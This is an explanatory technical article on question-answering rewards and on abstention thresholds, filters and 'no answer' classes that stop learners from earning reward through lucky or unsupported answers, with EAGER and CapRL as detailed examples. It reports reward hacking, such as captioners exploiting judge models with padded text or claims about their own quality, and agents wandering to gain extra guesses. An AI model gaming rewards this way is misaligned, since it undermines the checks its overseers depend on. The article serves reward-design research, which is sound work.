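# Abstention thresholds in question-answering rewards, as a defence against guessing

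## How a question-answering reward works, and why the most probable answer is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the learner, produces an output, such as a sequence of moves in a game or a paragraph of text. A scoring rule gives the output a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the learner to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is the only information the algorithm has about how good an output is, so if an easier behaviour scores as well as the intended one, training will tend to reinforce the easier behaviour. This is usually called reward hacking.

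A question-answering reward uses a second model to score a learner's output. This answering model receives the output and a question whose answer the designers already know, and the learner earns a reward when the answering model answers correctly. The designers take a correct answer as a sign that the output carried the information, which is often true. But the answering model can also be right by luck or for reasons unrelated to the output, and the learner still earns the reward. An abstention threshold guards against this by setting a minimum score for answers. When an answer scores below it, the answering model abstains and the learner receives no reward.

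### The loop from goal to payment

For example, an agent in a small simulated room receives the instruction "put the red ball next to the blue box". A program hides one word, which gives the question "put the ___ ball next to the blue box" and a known answer, red. The agent then moves about and handles objects, and its trajectory, the record of what it observed and did, is the evidence. The answering model, usually frozen while the agent trains, receives the question and the trajectory but not the original instruction, and returns a colour. The program gives a reward if the colour matches the hidden word and nothing otherwise. The training algorithm then updates the agent, and the loop repeats.

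*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to an agent's trajectory, and *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to image captions. In *CapRL*, a language model that cannot see the picture answers "What color is the frisbee?" from a caption containing the words "red frisbee". The question can also be a yes/no question about the whole task. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) gave a model video clips and questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

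Xing and colleagues based their reward on questions because ratings by a judge model had proved easy to exploit. Captioners trained on such ratings became wordier or briefer, depending on which the judge favoured. Requiring an exact match between two answers leaves less room for such preferences. Each question scores 1 if the answering model's answer equals the known answer and 0 otherwise, and the caption's reward is the average over several questions. The caption affects the reward only by influencing the answering model, and it may have no influence.

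### Why there is always an answer

An answering model with a fixed list of *k* possible answers assigns each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Asking for the most probable answer always returns an answer, though its probability can be as low as 1/*k*. With six colours and no relevant information, the probabilities might be 0.18, 0.17, 0.17 and so on. The program still receives a colour, and the comparison step treats it the same as a colour with a probability of 0.99.

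A language model that writes free text could in principle reply that it does not know, but it may not do so dependably. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on questions with and without retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without and 52% with. Part of this drop is legitimate, because the documents often contained the answer. But the models also answered when the documents were insufficient, and they were right in 35–62% of those cases. The exact range deserves little weight, because the models date from 2024 and an automatic rater with about 93% accuracy judged which documents were insufficient. Still, a rule that only compares answers would have rewarded every one of those correct answers.

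### Three routes to an unsupported right answer

Luck is the simplest route. Objects in the rooms that Carta and colleagues used come in six colours, so a blind guess at a hidden colour is right one time in six. For a single question that may be tolerable. Their procedure, however, puts the question again at every step until the answering model gets it right, which makes sense if the aim is to pay the agent as soon as the evidence is in. Suppose that the answering model has no information and draws a fresh colour each time. It misses ten times running with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16, so the chance of at least one hit in ten steps is about 84%. The chance passes one half at the fourth step. In general, with *k* answers and *n* steps, it is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ. (This is the arithmetic for an answering model without safeguards; Carta and colleagues trained theirs to decline.)

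This depends heavily on the assumption that the model makes a fresh guess at each step. A frozen model given almost the same trajectory at step five as at step four will probably return the same colour, and if it returns one colour throughout, it is still right only one time in six. A model that tried each colour in turn would be certain to guess correctly by the sixth step. Real answering models presumably fall in between, because each new observation shifts the probabilities a little. Since wrong guesses are not penalised, an agent can get more chances at a correct answer just by wandering for longer, and training can reinforce that behaviour.

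The same problem arises for video judges. Du and colleagues cut each episode in a simulated household into clips and counted the episode as a success if the judge passed any clip. They used this rule to evaluate their judge, not to train an agent. If a judge wrongly passes one clip in twenty and its errors are independent, a failed episode of ten clips has a 40% chance of counting as a success.

A model can also get the right answer from the wording of the question. Carta and colleagues give the example of the goal "pick up the red ball then pick up the red ball". If the first colour is hidden, the model can copy the second. Background knowledge can also supply the answer. A model that has read enough text will say that a fire engine is red whether or not the caption mentions a colour. In multiple-choice questions, the answer options can give clues too. In the experiments of *Artifacts or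 Abduction* (2024), language models received only the options and could sometimes reconstruct the question from them. Even where the reconstructed question differed in meaning from the original, LLaMA chose the right option at a rate of 0.293, against 0.25 for random guessing. This advantage is small, but it does not average out over many questions as luck does.

The remaining route is elimination. If the only box in the room is red, then "pick up the ___ box" has one possible answer, and the answering model can find it by ruling out the other five colours. In multiple-choice questions the counterpart is a set of wrong options that nobody would choose. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separate this from luck with a formula. They studied models that answer the questions themselves and are right despite flawed reasoning, but the split carries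 over to an answering model that is right despite uninformative evidence. The probability of a right answer is then

(1 − λ)·*s* + λ/*n*,

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and *s* is the model's systematic preference for the right option over the others. Suppose that half the weight is guessing and *s* is 0.8. With four options the probability is 0.525. With ten it is 0.45, if *s* stays as it was. Extra options shrink only the second term, and a model that eliminates them as easily as the first few will go on being right.

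In practice the routes mix. If a room has one red box and one blue box, two of the six candidates remain, and a guess between them is right half the time. Ten independent guesses will almost certainly include a correct one.

### Confidence is not support

A confidence threshold, the most obvious remedy, fails in the room with a single red box. Before the agent has moved, the answering model receives a view of the room and the question "pick up the ___ box", and it may well give red a probability of 0.99. That confidence is justified, because the only box is red. A rule that rewards only answers with a probability above 0.9 will therefore reward the agent at step zero, when it has done nothing.

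Confidence is the probability of "red" given the question and everything else the answering model receives, including the furniture. What the learner did or wrote supports the answer if it is the reason the answer is available. One way to tell confidence and support apart is to imagine removing the learner's contribution or replacing it with some other behaviour. If "red" remains just as probable, the contribution did not support it, however confident the answering model was.

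This notion is narrower than the one Joren and colleagues use. They call a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it, so a view of the room with one box is sufficient by their definition. That definition suits a search system, where it does not matter who put the information there. For a reward, who put it there matters a great deal, and in this example the agent did not paint the box.

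A confidence threshold is still worth having. It prevents rewards for a blind guess among six colours, where the top probability is near 0.17, or between two boxes, where it is near 0.5. It does not prevent rewards for complete elimination, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 is unlikely to change that. The higher threshold may instead reject trajectories that deserve a reward. If the agent picks up the red box after several detours, for example, the answering model may give "red" a probability of only 0.7. The rule then withholds a reward the agent earned, while still rewarding complete elimination. For their robot-arm tasks, Du and colleagues used a different rule, which counts an episode as a success only if the judge fails the first clip and passes the last. That rule excludes whatever was already true at the start, which no confidence threshold can do alone.

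### Spurious reward, missed reward and reward precision

A spurious reward (a false positive) is given for an answer that the evidence does not support, while a missed reward (a false negative) is withheld from an answer that the evidence does support. Reward precision is the share of rewarded answers that the evidence supports.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) labelled 40 robot trajectories by hand and compared the labels with a vision-language model's direct yes/no verdicts on whether the robot had completed its task. "Support" here means that the robot succeeded.

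| | Evidence supports the answer | Evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward paid** | Earned reward: 15 | Spurious reward: 8 |
| **No reward paid** | Missed reward: 7 | Correctly withheld: 10 |

Reward precision is 15 out of 23, or 65%. The judge also missed 7 of the 22 successes, about a third. Because there are only 40 trajectories, the 95% interval around that 65% is wide, from roughly 45% to 81%. Rewarding every trajectory would have given a precision of 22 out of 40, or 55%, so using the judge's verdicts improved precision by about ten points.

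Precision depends on the learner as well as on the answering model. If the same judge, with the same error rates, watched a robot that succeeded one time in ten, only about 15% of the rewards it paid would be earned. Luck behaves in the same way. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the probability of success as a part that comes from reasoning plus a part that comes from guessing on the remainder. They too have in mind a learner that answers for itself. Put support in the place of reasoning, let *p* be the share of outputs that support the answer, and assume one guess among *k* options whenever support is missing. Reward precision is then

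*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*).

With six colours, precision is 86% for an agent that earns its reward half the time, and 24% for one that earns it one time in twenty. Spurious rewards therefore make up a larger share of rewards early in training, when the learner has most to learn from the few it gets.

Some training algorithms make this worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Xing and colleagues used for their captions, draws a group of outputs for each prompt and weights each one by how its reward compares with the rest of the group. Wang and colleagues calculate these weights for outputs marked either right or wrong. In a group of 16, a single rewarded output receives a weight of √15, about 3.87, but if half the group is rewarded, each rewarded output receives a weight of 1. A lone correct guess therefore has nearly four times as much influence on training as a correct answer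 in an evenly divided group, and GRPO cannot detect that it was a guess.

How much damage follows is not entirely clear. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write code, with rewards from test suites that let some wrong programs through. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive weight went to faulty code. Yet performance on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 percentage points from that of models trained on sound tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward checkers, the outcome depends on the structure of the errors, on whether the learner is already inclined to produce outputs that exploit them, and on conditions such as the training budget and the supply of legitimate reward. Scattered errors do less harm than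 errors the learner can trigger at will. Both works deal with checkers for code and mathematics, so applying their findings to question-answering models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Training can seem to go well even when the reward is faulty, which is a reason not to judge a reward by apparent progress. *Checking the Checkers* reviews results in which random rewards raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. In the code experiments, the models with the leaky tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the others, which would have looked like progress to anyone who watched only the reward curve.

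## Choosing questions that cannot be answered without the evidence

Some questions can be answered without the evidence. Filtering them out before training takes little effort and leaves less guessing for an abstention threshold to catch. Xing and colleagues built such a filter for the multiple-choice questions in *CapRL*, their reward for image captions.

### Asking with and without the image

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that takes both images and text, wrote five questions for each image, with four options each. A much smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then answered every question with the image and again without it. For a question *q* about an image *I*, with known answer *a*, the rule is to keep the question only if

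*M*(*q*, *I*) = *a* and *M*(*q*) ≠ *a*,

where *M* stands for the filtering model's answer. Requiring a right answer with the image removes questions that the image does not settle, as well as many with a faulty answer key. Requiring a wrong answer without it removes questions such as the colour of a fire engine. About 75,000 images and their remaining questions made up the training set.

Because Qwen2.5-VL-3B was also the model that Xing and colleagues went on to train, the first requirement drops any question about a detail that the model could not yet make out, and a caption that later includes the detail earns nothing for it. This was probably acceptable in *CapRL*, because the method needs few questions. With one question per image, the trained captioner averaged 48.0 on five benchmarks, against 48.5 with two or three and 40.6 before training. Each score is a text-only model's accuracy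 when it answers the benchmark's questions from the captions.

For questions about agents, the blind condition should show the starting view and hide only what the agent did. In the room with a single red box, hiding the whole trajectory also hides the room, so a model has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the colour in "pick up the ___ box". The question then passes the filter, even though the starting view is enough to answer it.

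### How many blind trials

The formula describes one blind trial, which is a weak test. A question that the filtering model answers correctly 60% of the time without the image still has a 40% chance of getting through. Xing and colleagues asked each question four times with the image and four times without it, shuffling the options every time, and kept those with high accuracy with the image and low accuracy without it. They do not give the cut-offs, which matter a good deal. The table shows the chance of keeping a four-option question under several rules, assuming independent trials.

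| Rule for the blind trials | Blind accuracy 25% (pure luck) | Blind accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, wrong | 75% | 40% |
| Four trials, all wrong | 32% | 3% |
| Four trials, at most one right | 74% | 18% |
| Ten trials, at most three right | 78% | 5% |

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so requiring four wrong blind answers removes two-thirds of the sound questions along with nearly all the guessable ones. Running more trials and allowing a few correct answers works better. For their caption benchmark, *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ten shuffled trials per question and discarded any question on which blind accuracy exceeded a cut-off slightly above chance.

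More trials do not help when the filtering model and the answering model have different background knowledge. If the filtering model consistently gives a wrong answer, it fails every blind trial and the question survives. An answering model whose background knowledge supplies the right answer then gets the question right with any caption. The two models in *CapRL* were Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which are closely related, so the gap was probably modest. It would widen if someone reused the same questions with a larger answering model. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using Qwen2.5-72B both to filter the questions and to answer them. The obvious rule seems to be to run the blind trials on the answering model itself and repeat them whenever that model changes.

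Xing and colleagues also tested how leaky questions affect training. They trained one captioner on 20,000 examples that the filter had rejected for leakage and another on 20,000 that it had kept. The captioner trained on the rejected examples scored 1.1 points lower on average. The difference is small, but Xing and colleagues note that their filter was strict and that some of the rejected questions leaked very little. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of training on questions that are nearly all guessable.

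### Shuffled options and repeated questions

Language models tend to favour certain option positions. A model that favours A when unsure will be rewarded too often on questions whose right answer is at A. Xing and colleagues shuffle the options each time they ask a question, which makes the effect of this bias random, and then average over *N* randomly drawn questions to reduce the noise. The average benchmark score was 47.3 with *N* = 1, 47.6 with *N* = 2, 48.4 with *N* = 4 and 48.3 with *N* = 8. The scores for four and eight questions are too close to separate, so four look sufficient.

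A larger *N* can also cover more of the image, which might explain the gain equally well. The captioner trained with one question per image scored 48.0. If training repeated that question several times with shuffled options, as the method normally does, then repetition alone raised the score from 47.3 to 48.0, most of the full gain to 48.4.

Xing and colleagues extended the method to video in *CapRL++* (2026), keeping the filtering formula and setting *N* to 8. Their video captioners scored 43.9 with one draw (*N* = 1) and between 45.7 and 46.0 with two, four or eight. They also had two models write the questions, so that one model's habits would not affect every question.

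Rewards from judge models did much worse. When Xing and colleagues used UnifiedReward-2.0, a model trained to rate outputs, the captioner ended up producing only ":description", and its average over eleven benchmarks fell from 39.9 before training to 38.4. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge, the average rose to 42.5, but captions began to include assertions of their own quality. The question-based reward reached 48.3. These benchmarks resemble that reward, since a text-only model answers questions from captions in both, so some flaws in the captions may go undetected by either. A less circular test also supports the question-based reward. Xing and colleagues re-captioned the images of an existing dataset, DenseFusion-1M, and used the captions to train new vision-language models. These models averaged 59.9 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for models trained on the original captions.

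### Adding a "cannot answer" option

A caption may still leave out the answer to a question that passes the filter. An extra option lets the answering model decline in such cases. The prompt in *CapRL* contains two worked examples with a fifth option, "Can not answer based on the caption". It is unclear whether every training question had this option, because the prompt used to generate the questions specifies only four options.

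One of the examples is stricter than it needs to be. The caption describes a child waving a British flag, the question asks for the flag's colour, and the prompt gives "cannot answer" as correct. Yet anyone who knows the flag can infer "red, white, and blue" from the word "British". The instruction is meant to stop the answering model from relying on background knowledge, but here it also prevents the caption from being rewarded for information it provides.

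Caption benchmarks use the same device. In *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 answers questions about videos from captions alone, choosing among four content options and "Not Mentioned". With captions by GPT-4o, it chose the right answer 26.2% of the time and "Not Mentioned" 71.3%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, it would have scored about 44%, and two-fifths of its right answers would have been lucky guesses.

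*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), another caption evaluation, tells the model to answer "I don't know" when the caption does not settle the question, and forbids it from using anything it could infer from the question itself. Yang and colleagues tested how well a similar option works by supplying no caption. Qwen2.5-72B chose "cannot answer" 92.61% of the time and picked an answer the rest of the time. Anyone who uses an answering model for training could easily run this test first.

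### Correcting for chance

Suppose that a caption supports the answers to a share *s* of the questions, and that the answering model guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the usual correction for chance:

*s* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

With four options and an accuracy of 0.55, the corrected score is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40.

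Examiners often get the same result by deducting 1/(*k* − 1) for each wrong answer. A blind guess gains one point with probability 1/*k* and loses 1/(*k* − 1) with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, so it scores zero on average. In the example, 0.55 − 0.45/3 is again 0.40. The deduction has an advantage when the answering model can abstain, because a wrong answer then scores less than an abstention, whereas plain accuracy gives both zero.

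Yang and colleagues score captions in a similar way. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1/*K* + 0.05, where *K* is the number of content options. With four options that is 0.30, so a caption that leaves the answering model with less than a 30% chance of being right scores worse on average than one that leads it to decline. This suits a benchmark meant to penalise misleading captions, but in a training reward an empty caption would score up to 0.30 per question. Subtracting 0.30 from every score gives 0.70 for a right answer, −0.30 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot answer", which keeps the same preferences but gives no reward for declining.

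Both corrections assume that the answering model guesses evenly among all the options. If it can rule out two of four, a guess between the other two earns an average of 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3, or one third of a point, which is less than it would earn without a correction but still more than zero.

### What cancels when outputs are compared

GRPO, the training algorithm behind *CapRL*, compares captions of the same image by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes much of the correction for chance unnecessary. If the guessing rate is *g*, a caption's expected reward is

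*s* + (1 − *s*)*g* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*s*.

Every caption in the group receives the same *g*, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. The correction only shifts and rescales rewards, and GRPO undoes both changes. When every question has the same number of options, training on corrected scores therefore gives the same weights as training on raw accuracy.

Abstention can be worthwhile even where the average effect of guessing cancels, because guessing still adds noise to the reward. For eight four-option questions with no support in the caption, luck alone gives the reward a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/8), or about 0.15. Adding support for one of the eight answers raises the expected reward by only 0.09, so a more informative caption can easily score below a luckier one. With a single question the standard deviation is 0.43, which fits the poor result at *N* = 1. Luck does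 not favour any particular kind of caption, so over many groups it mostly slows learning. But in a group where no caption supports any answer, dividing by the standard deviation scales differences due to luck up to the size of real ones. If the answering model abstains instead, all those captions score zero and the noise disappears.

The cancellation also depends on every output having the same guessing rate. As written, the *CapRL* formula draws questions separately for each caption, so one caption may get easier questions than another. Using the same questions for the whole group would fix this. The problem is harder to fix for an agent that gets another guess at every step, because longer episodes have higher guessing rates.

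Ruling out only some of the options also still earns credit. Suppose the question is "What is the woman holding?" and the options are surfboard, beach ball, snow shovel and ski pole. A caption that places her on a beach but omits the object leaves two plausible options, so a guess succeeds half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for an uninformative caption. The beach caption has better odds on every draw, so training will reinforce it. This may be harmless for captions, since the beach is worth mentioning, but it is worse for an agent that can rule out colours by looking around the room without ever touching the ball.

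A captioner can also raise its hit rate by including more details. Xing and colleagues found that video captions grew during training as the captioner tried to include more possible answers, until over 30% of outputs hit the length limit. They added a brevity reward that stays at its full value up to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and falls to zero at 3,072. Even with this reward, the final model's recall (the share of reference details that the captions include) on one benchmark, Dream-1K, rose from 33.4% to 45.4% while its precision (the share of caption details that count as correct) fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. Xing and colleagues attribute part of the fall to valid details that the shorter reference captions lack. Still, a reward based only on right answers doesn't directly penalize false details that the questions don't cover.

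### Subtracting the blind probability

Where the answering model gives probabilities, a designer can subtract the probability of the blind answer instead of discarding the question. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that reason through a question before answering it. It measures the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the reference answer after reasoning, *r*, and without reasoning, *r*′. The reward is *r* − *r*′, with negative values set to zero. The "blind" condition here hides the model's own reasoning, and there is no separate evidence. If the same reward compared answers with and without evidence, the single red box example would earn 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, while a rise from 0.17 to 0.70 would earn 0.53.

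Removing the subtraction lowered Yu and colleagues' score from 55.4 to 52.7 on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5 to 54.1 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. The reason is not obvious, because the baseline *r*′ is the same for every response to a question and so should cancel in a group comparison. Setting negative values to zero can still matter, because it removes the differences between responses whose reasoning made the right answer less likely. It also changes the spread of rewards, which Yu and colleagues use to decide which questions to drop during training. The gain from subtraction may come from either of these changes, or partly from variation between runs.

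## Teaching the answering model to decline: the no-answer class in EAGER

A question that passes every filter can still be asked too early. At the start of an episode the agent has done nothing, so no answer has any support, but an answering model that can only choose among colours will choose one anyway. In EAGER (2022), Carta and colleagues dealt with this by training the answering model to decline. It is a small-scale case, with grid rooms, instructions written by a program, and an answering model that learns only from demonstrations in those rooms. It is still worth studying closely because they recorded how the refusals affected learning and where they caused trouble.

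### From an instruction to a bonus

EAGER runs in BabyAI, a platform for training agents to follow instructions in simulated rooms measuring eight by eight tiles. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and normally receives no reward until it completes the whole task. If it finishes at step *N* of at most *H*, it receives 20(1 − 0.9*N*/*H*). An untrained agent rarely puts the right ball next to the right box by accident, so it has little to learn from, and EAGER therefore adds smaller rewards along the way.

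A program masks each noun and adjective of the instruction in turn, so "put the red ball next to the blue box" gives four questions. At every step, the answering model assigns a probability to every possible output for each open question, and one of these outputs is "no answer". If the most probable output is the masked word, the agent receives a bonus of

λ × *p*,

where *p* is the probability of that word and λ is a constant, and the program closes the question. If "no answer" or a wrong word has the highest probability, the agent receives nothing and the question stays open.

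Carta and colleagues made the bonus proportional to *p*, the answering model's confidence, to favour direct routes. They expected a roundabout trajectory to be harder to interpret, which would lower *p*. This also limits what a guess can earn, since a correct guess among six colours brings only about a sixth of the full bonus.

A lucky guess also closes the question, so the agent can't earn a reward for it later. Suppose the answering model guesses "red" at step three, assigning it a probability of 0.2, and the agent picks up the red ball at step twenty, when the probability would have been 0.95. The agent receives 0.2λ at step three for doing nothing, then no reward for picking up the ball.

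### Keeping the bonuses below the real reward

An agent might learn to collect bonuses without ever finishing the task. To prevent this, Carta and colleagues compare the best possible failure with the worst possible success. A failed episode with *k* questions can earn at most λ*k* in bonuses. A successful episode is worth at least γ^*H* *r*_*H*, where *r*_*H* is the reward for finishing at the last permitted step and γ, here 0.99, is the factor by which the training algorithm discounts rewards for each step of delay. The bonus constant should therefore satisfy

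λ < γ^*H* *r*_*H* / *k*.

In the one-room version of the "put next to" task, *k* is 4, *H* is 128 and *r*_*H* is 2, which gives a limit of about 0.14. Carta and colleagues used 2.4 instead. They assumed that a trained agent would need at most 40 steps, and a success at step 40 is worth much more than one at step 128.

The larger bonus gives the agent a stronger signal, but the guarantee then covers only fast successes. A success at step 60 has a discounted value of 6.3, while a failed episode in which the answering model gave all four right answers immediately, with full confidence, would be worth 9.6. This case is extreme, but it shows that capping the bonuses does not make early guesses harmless.

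A second safeguard removes the bonuses from successful episodes. At the final step *N*, the program subtracts every earlier bonus, scaled up to undo the discounting:

*r*′_*N* = *r*_*N* − Σ γ^(*t*−*N*) *b*_*t*,

where *b*_*t* is the bonus at step *t*. Take an agent that receives a bonus of 2 at step 10 and finishes at step 40, where the task reward is 14.4. The program subtracts 2 × 0.99⁻³⁰, or 2.7, leaving 11.7. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonus and the reduced reward add up to 9.6, which is what the task reward would have been worth on its own. When Carta and colleagues left out the subtraction, the agent learned faster at first but then settled on a worse policy.

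Spurious bonuses therefore cancel out of the total only if the episode succeeds. The answering model's ability to decline matters most early in training, when nearly every episode fails. The algorithm is then mostly comparing failed episodes with each other, so the bonuses alone determine which behaviour it reinforces.

### Unanswerable questions before EAGER

The idea of a model that can decline came from research on reading comprehension. The first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) paired each question with a paragraph that contained the answer, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that best fitted the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to be on topic and made sure that each paragraph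 contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph also mentions.

The best model's score depended heavily on how the unanswerable questions were made. Rajpurkar and colleagues also generated two sets automatically, one by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared many of their words, the other by swapping names, numbers and antonyms in the question. The best model scored 83.0 and 89.6 on these sets, but 67.6 on the handwritten one. (The score, F1, measures overlap with the right answer and gives full marks for a correct refusal.) These were 2018 models, so the absolute scores mean little now, but the gap of at least 15 points shows that a model can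 learn to reject crudely made unanswerable questions and still answer carefully made ones. On the handwritten questions, about half of the wrong answers were exactly the tempting phrase that the crowdworker had planted.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, applied the idea to scoring generated text. They wrote questions from a source document and had a model answer them from a summary. The model could output "unanswerable", and one minus the probability of that output measured how answerable the question was from the summary. They preferred this to comparing answers word by word, since "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have no words in common. However, a summary can earn credit for answering a question wrongly. *QuestEval* guards against this with a separate check that takes questions from the summary and compares the answers with the source. *QFS-Composer*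 (2026), which deals with summaries in languages with few resources, still describes the same measure of answerability.

To get more unanswerable examples, Scialom and colleagues shuffled their training data, pairing each question with a paragraph from another example. The average correlation between their metric and human ratings was 33.1 with the shuffled examples and 32.4 without. On a second dataset, which had ratings only for factual consistency, it was 30.4 with them and 28.5 without. These gains are small, but the model had already trained on the handwritten questions from SQuAD, so the experiment shows only what shuffling adds to those.

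Carta and colleagues name *QuestEval* as an inspiration, and Sylvain Lamprier worked on both. In EAGER, the instruction replaces the source document and the trajectory replaces the summary. EAGER's bonus also requires a correct answer, unlike *QuestEval*'s measure of answerability.

### Pairing trajectories with questions from other goals

To train the answering model, Carta and colleagues had a scripted bot solve BabyAI tasks and collected 7,500 successful trajectories for each of four task types. They masked the instruction the bot had followed to create questions with known answers. To teach the model to decline, they also drew a goal for each new trajectory from the last three the bot had used. If that goal differed from the trajectory's own, they turned it into questions labelled "no answer".

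In one example from EAGER, the trajectory shows an agent putting a red box next to a blue ball. The question, which comes from another goal, is "take the red ___ next to the blue key". A model that matched only the first half of the question would answer "box". Since the agent never put anything next to a blue key, the correct output is "no answer".

Such pairs also discourage the model from guessing by elimination. Suppose the trajectory shows an agent fetching a green key in a room whose only box is blue, and the borrowed question is "pick up the ___ box". Ruling out the other colours gives "blue", but the label is "no answer". The model can get such pairs right by checking what the agent did with the box, but not by looking only at the box's colour.

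Most random pairs are easy to reject, so Carta and colleagues kept more of the difficult ones. If the two goals have *n* words in common, the probability of keeping a question is

0.325 / (1 + exp(6.75 − 3*n*)) + 0.095.

This gives a probability of about 0.10 for no shared words, 0.20 for two and 0.42 for four, so a near-miss with four shared words is about four times as likely to enter the training set as a pair with none. Carta and colleagues chose the constants by trial so that "no answer" would be about as frequent as other answers.

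EAGER does not specify which words count as shared. Any two "put next to" instructions share "put", "the", "next" and "to", so if these words count, the formula hardly distinguishes near-misses from the rest. Counting only colours and objects would avoid this. Word overlap was also a weak guide to difficulty in Rajpurkar and colleagues' experiments, but it should work better in BabyAI, where instructions are short and each colour or object changes the task.

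One drawback of near-misses is that some are answerable. To put a red box next to a blue ball, an agent must first pick up the red box. If the borrowed goal is "pick up the red box", the trajectory supports the answer "red", and the label "no answer" is wrong. Training on such a pair teaches the model to withhold a reward the agent has earned. How often this happened in EAGER depends on the order of the bot's goals. Rajpurkar and colleagues found the same kind of error among their handwritten questions, where 7% of a sample of 100 were answerable.

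### What the refusals did for learning

Carta and colleagues trained agents on the "put next to" task with and without the no-answer class, and with either the proportional bonus or a fixed one. The no-answer class and the proportional bonus each made learning faster, whether or not the other was present. The evidence is limited to learning curves from four random seeds per variant, with no table of results, and covers only the speed of learning. Carta and colleagues did not count the spurious bonuses in each variant, so it is plausible but untested that the gain came from fewer guesses.

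A second experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. It trained agents with versions of the answering model saved at several points in that model's own training, and measured each version's success rate on test questions. Agents learned about equally well with any version whose success rate was above 0.56. A curve fitted to more runs put the cutoff near 0.52, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

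At first, the weaker versions of the answering model gave more right answers about the agent's trajectories than the stronger ones. They spread their probabilities more evenly over the possible answers and often hit the right one by chance. The stronger versions mostly declined, so their agents received fewer bonuses, yet these agents learned faster. With the weaker versions, the share of right answers rose for a while as the agent followed whatever path produced them, then fell once it had learned to finish the task. More frequent rewards went with a worse answering model, but the versions also differed in how well they understood trajectories in general, so declining may not account for the whole difference.

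The answering model did not need to be very accurate. One trained on two-part instructions, such as "put the blue key next to the red box before you open the grey door", answered 74% of test questions correctly for goals it had seen in training and 67% for new ones. Recognising a successful trajectory evidently takes much less data than producing one, because the demonstrations were far too few to train an agent by imitation. An agent that copied them completed none of its "put next to" tasks, and earlier work had needed at least 244,000 demonstrations to learn such tasks that way.

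Carta and colleagues compared the whole method with ELLA, which rewards simpler instructions that a human expert has selected, and with RIDE, which rewards actions that change the surroundings. EAGER did better than RIDE on the "put next to" and two-part tasks and at least matched ELLA on most tasks. They overstate the evidence for a difference between EAGER and ELLA on a task that requires finding a key and unlocking a door. EAGER's final average reward was 0.890 and ELLA's was 0.877, and they report a *p*-value of about 10⁻³¹, which four runs per method cannot support. If the standard deviations they give, 0.011 and 0.0006, describe variation between runs, the same test gives a *p*-value of roughly 0.09.

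### Declining too often

The no-answer class also caused missed rewards. The bot that supplied the demonstrations walks almost straight to its target, whereas an untrained agent wanders and bumps into things. An answering model trained only on the bot's trajectories tends to treat the agent's less direct ones as mismatches and output "no answer", even when the agent has done something useful.

The remedy was to add random actions to some of the demonstrations. The bot acted normally in 45% of them. In the rest, it took a random action at each step with a probability of 0.1 (35% of demonstrations), 0.4 (10%) or 0.8 (10%). Carta and colleagues discarded every trajectory in which the bot failed, so the trajectories that the answering model saw with the right instruction were all successful, though some were clumsy. On both tasks used for the comparison, agents trained with this model learned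 faster because the bonuses started earlier.

A model that accepts clumsier evidence may also accept weaker evidence. Carta and colleagues did not measure whether spurious rewards increased along with earned ones, but the faster learning suggests that the trade-off was worthwhile in BabyAI.

Even with the noisy demonstrations, EAGER started slowly on the two-part tasks, and ELLA was ahead for the first 150 million frames (single steps of the simulation). EAGER then overtook ELLA. The two were roughly level between 350 and 650 million frames, after which EAGER pulled ahead on goals that included "put next to". Carta and colleagues attribute the slow start to short and noisy trajectories, for which the answering model declined to answer too often.

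### After the first answer

Carta and colleagues also examined a hundred trajectories in which the answering model could have guessed from the wording of the question or, in some cases, by elimination. They found none in which it guessed right from the start. With a sample of a hundred, the true rate of such guesses could still be as high as about 3%, but the result is encouraging because these were the cases where guessing was most likely.

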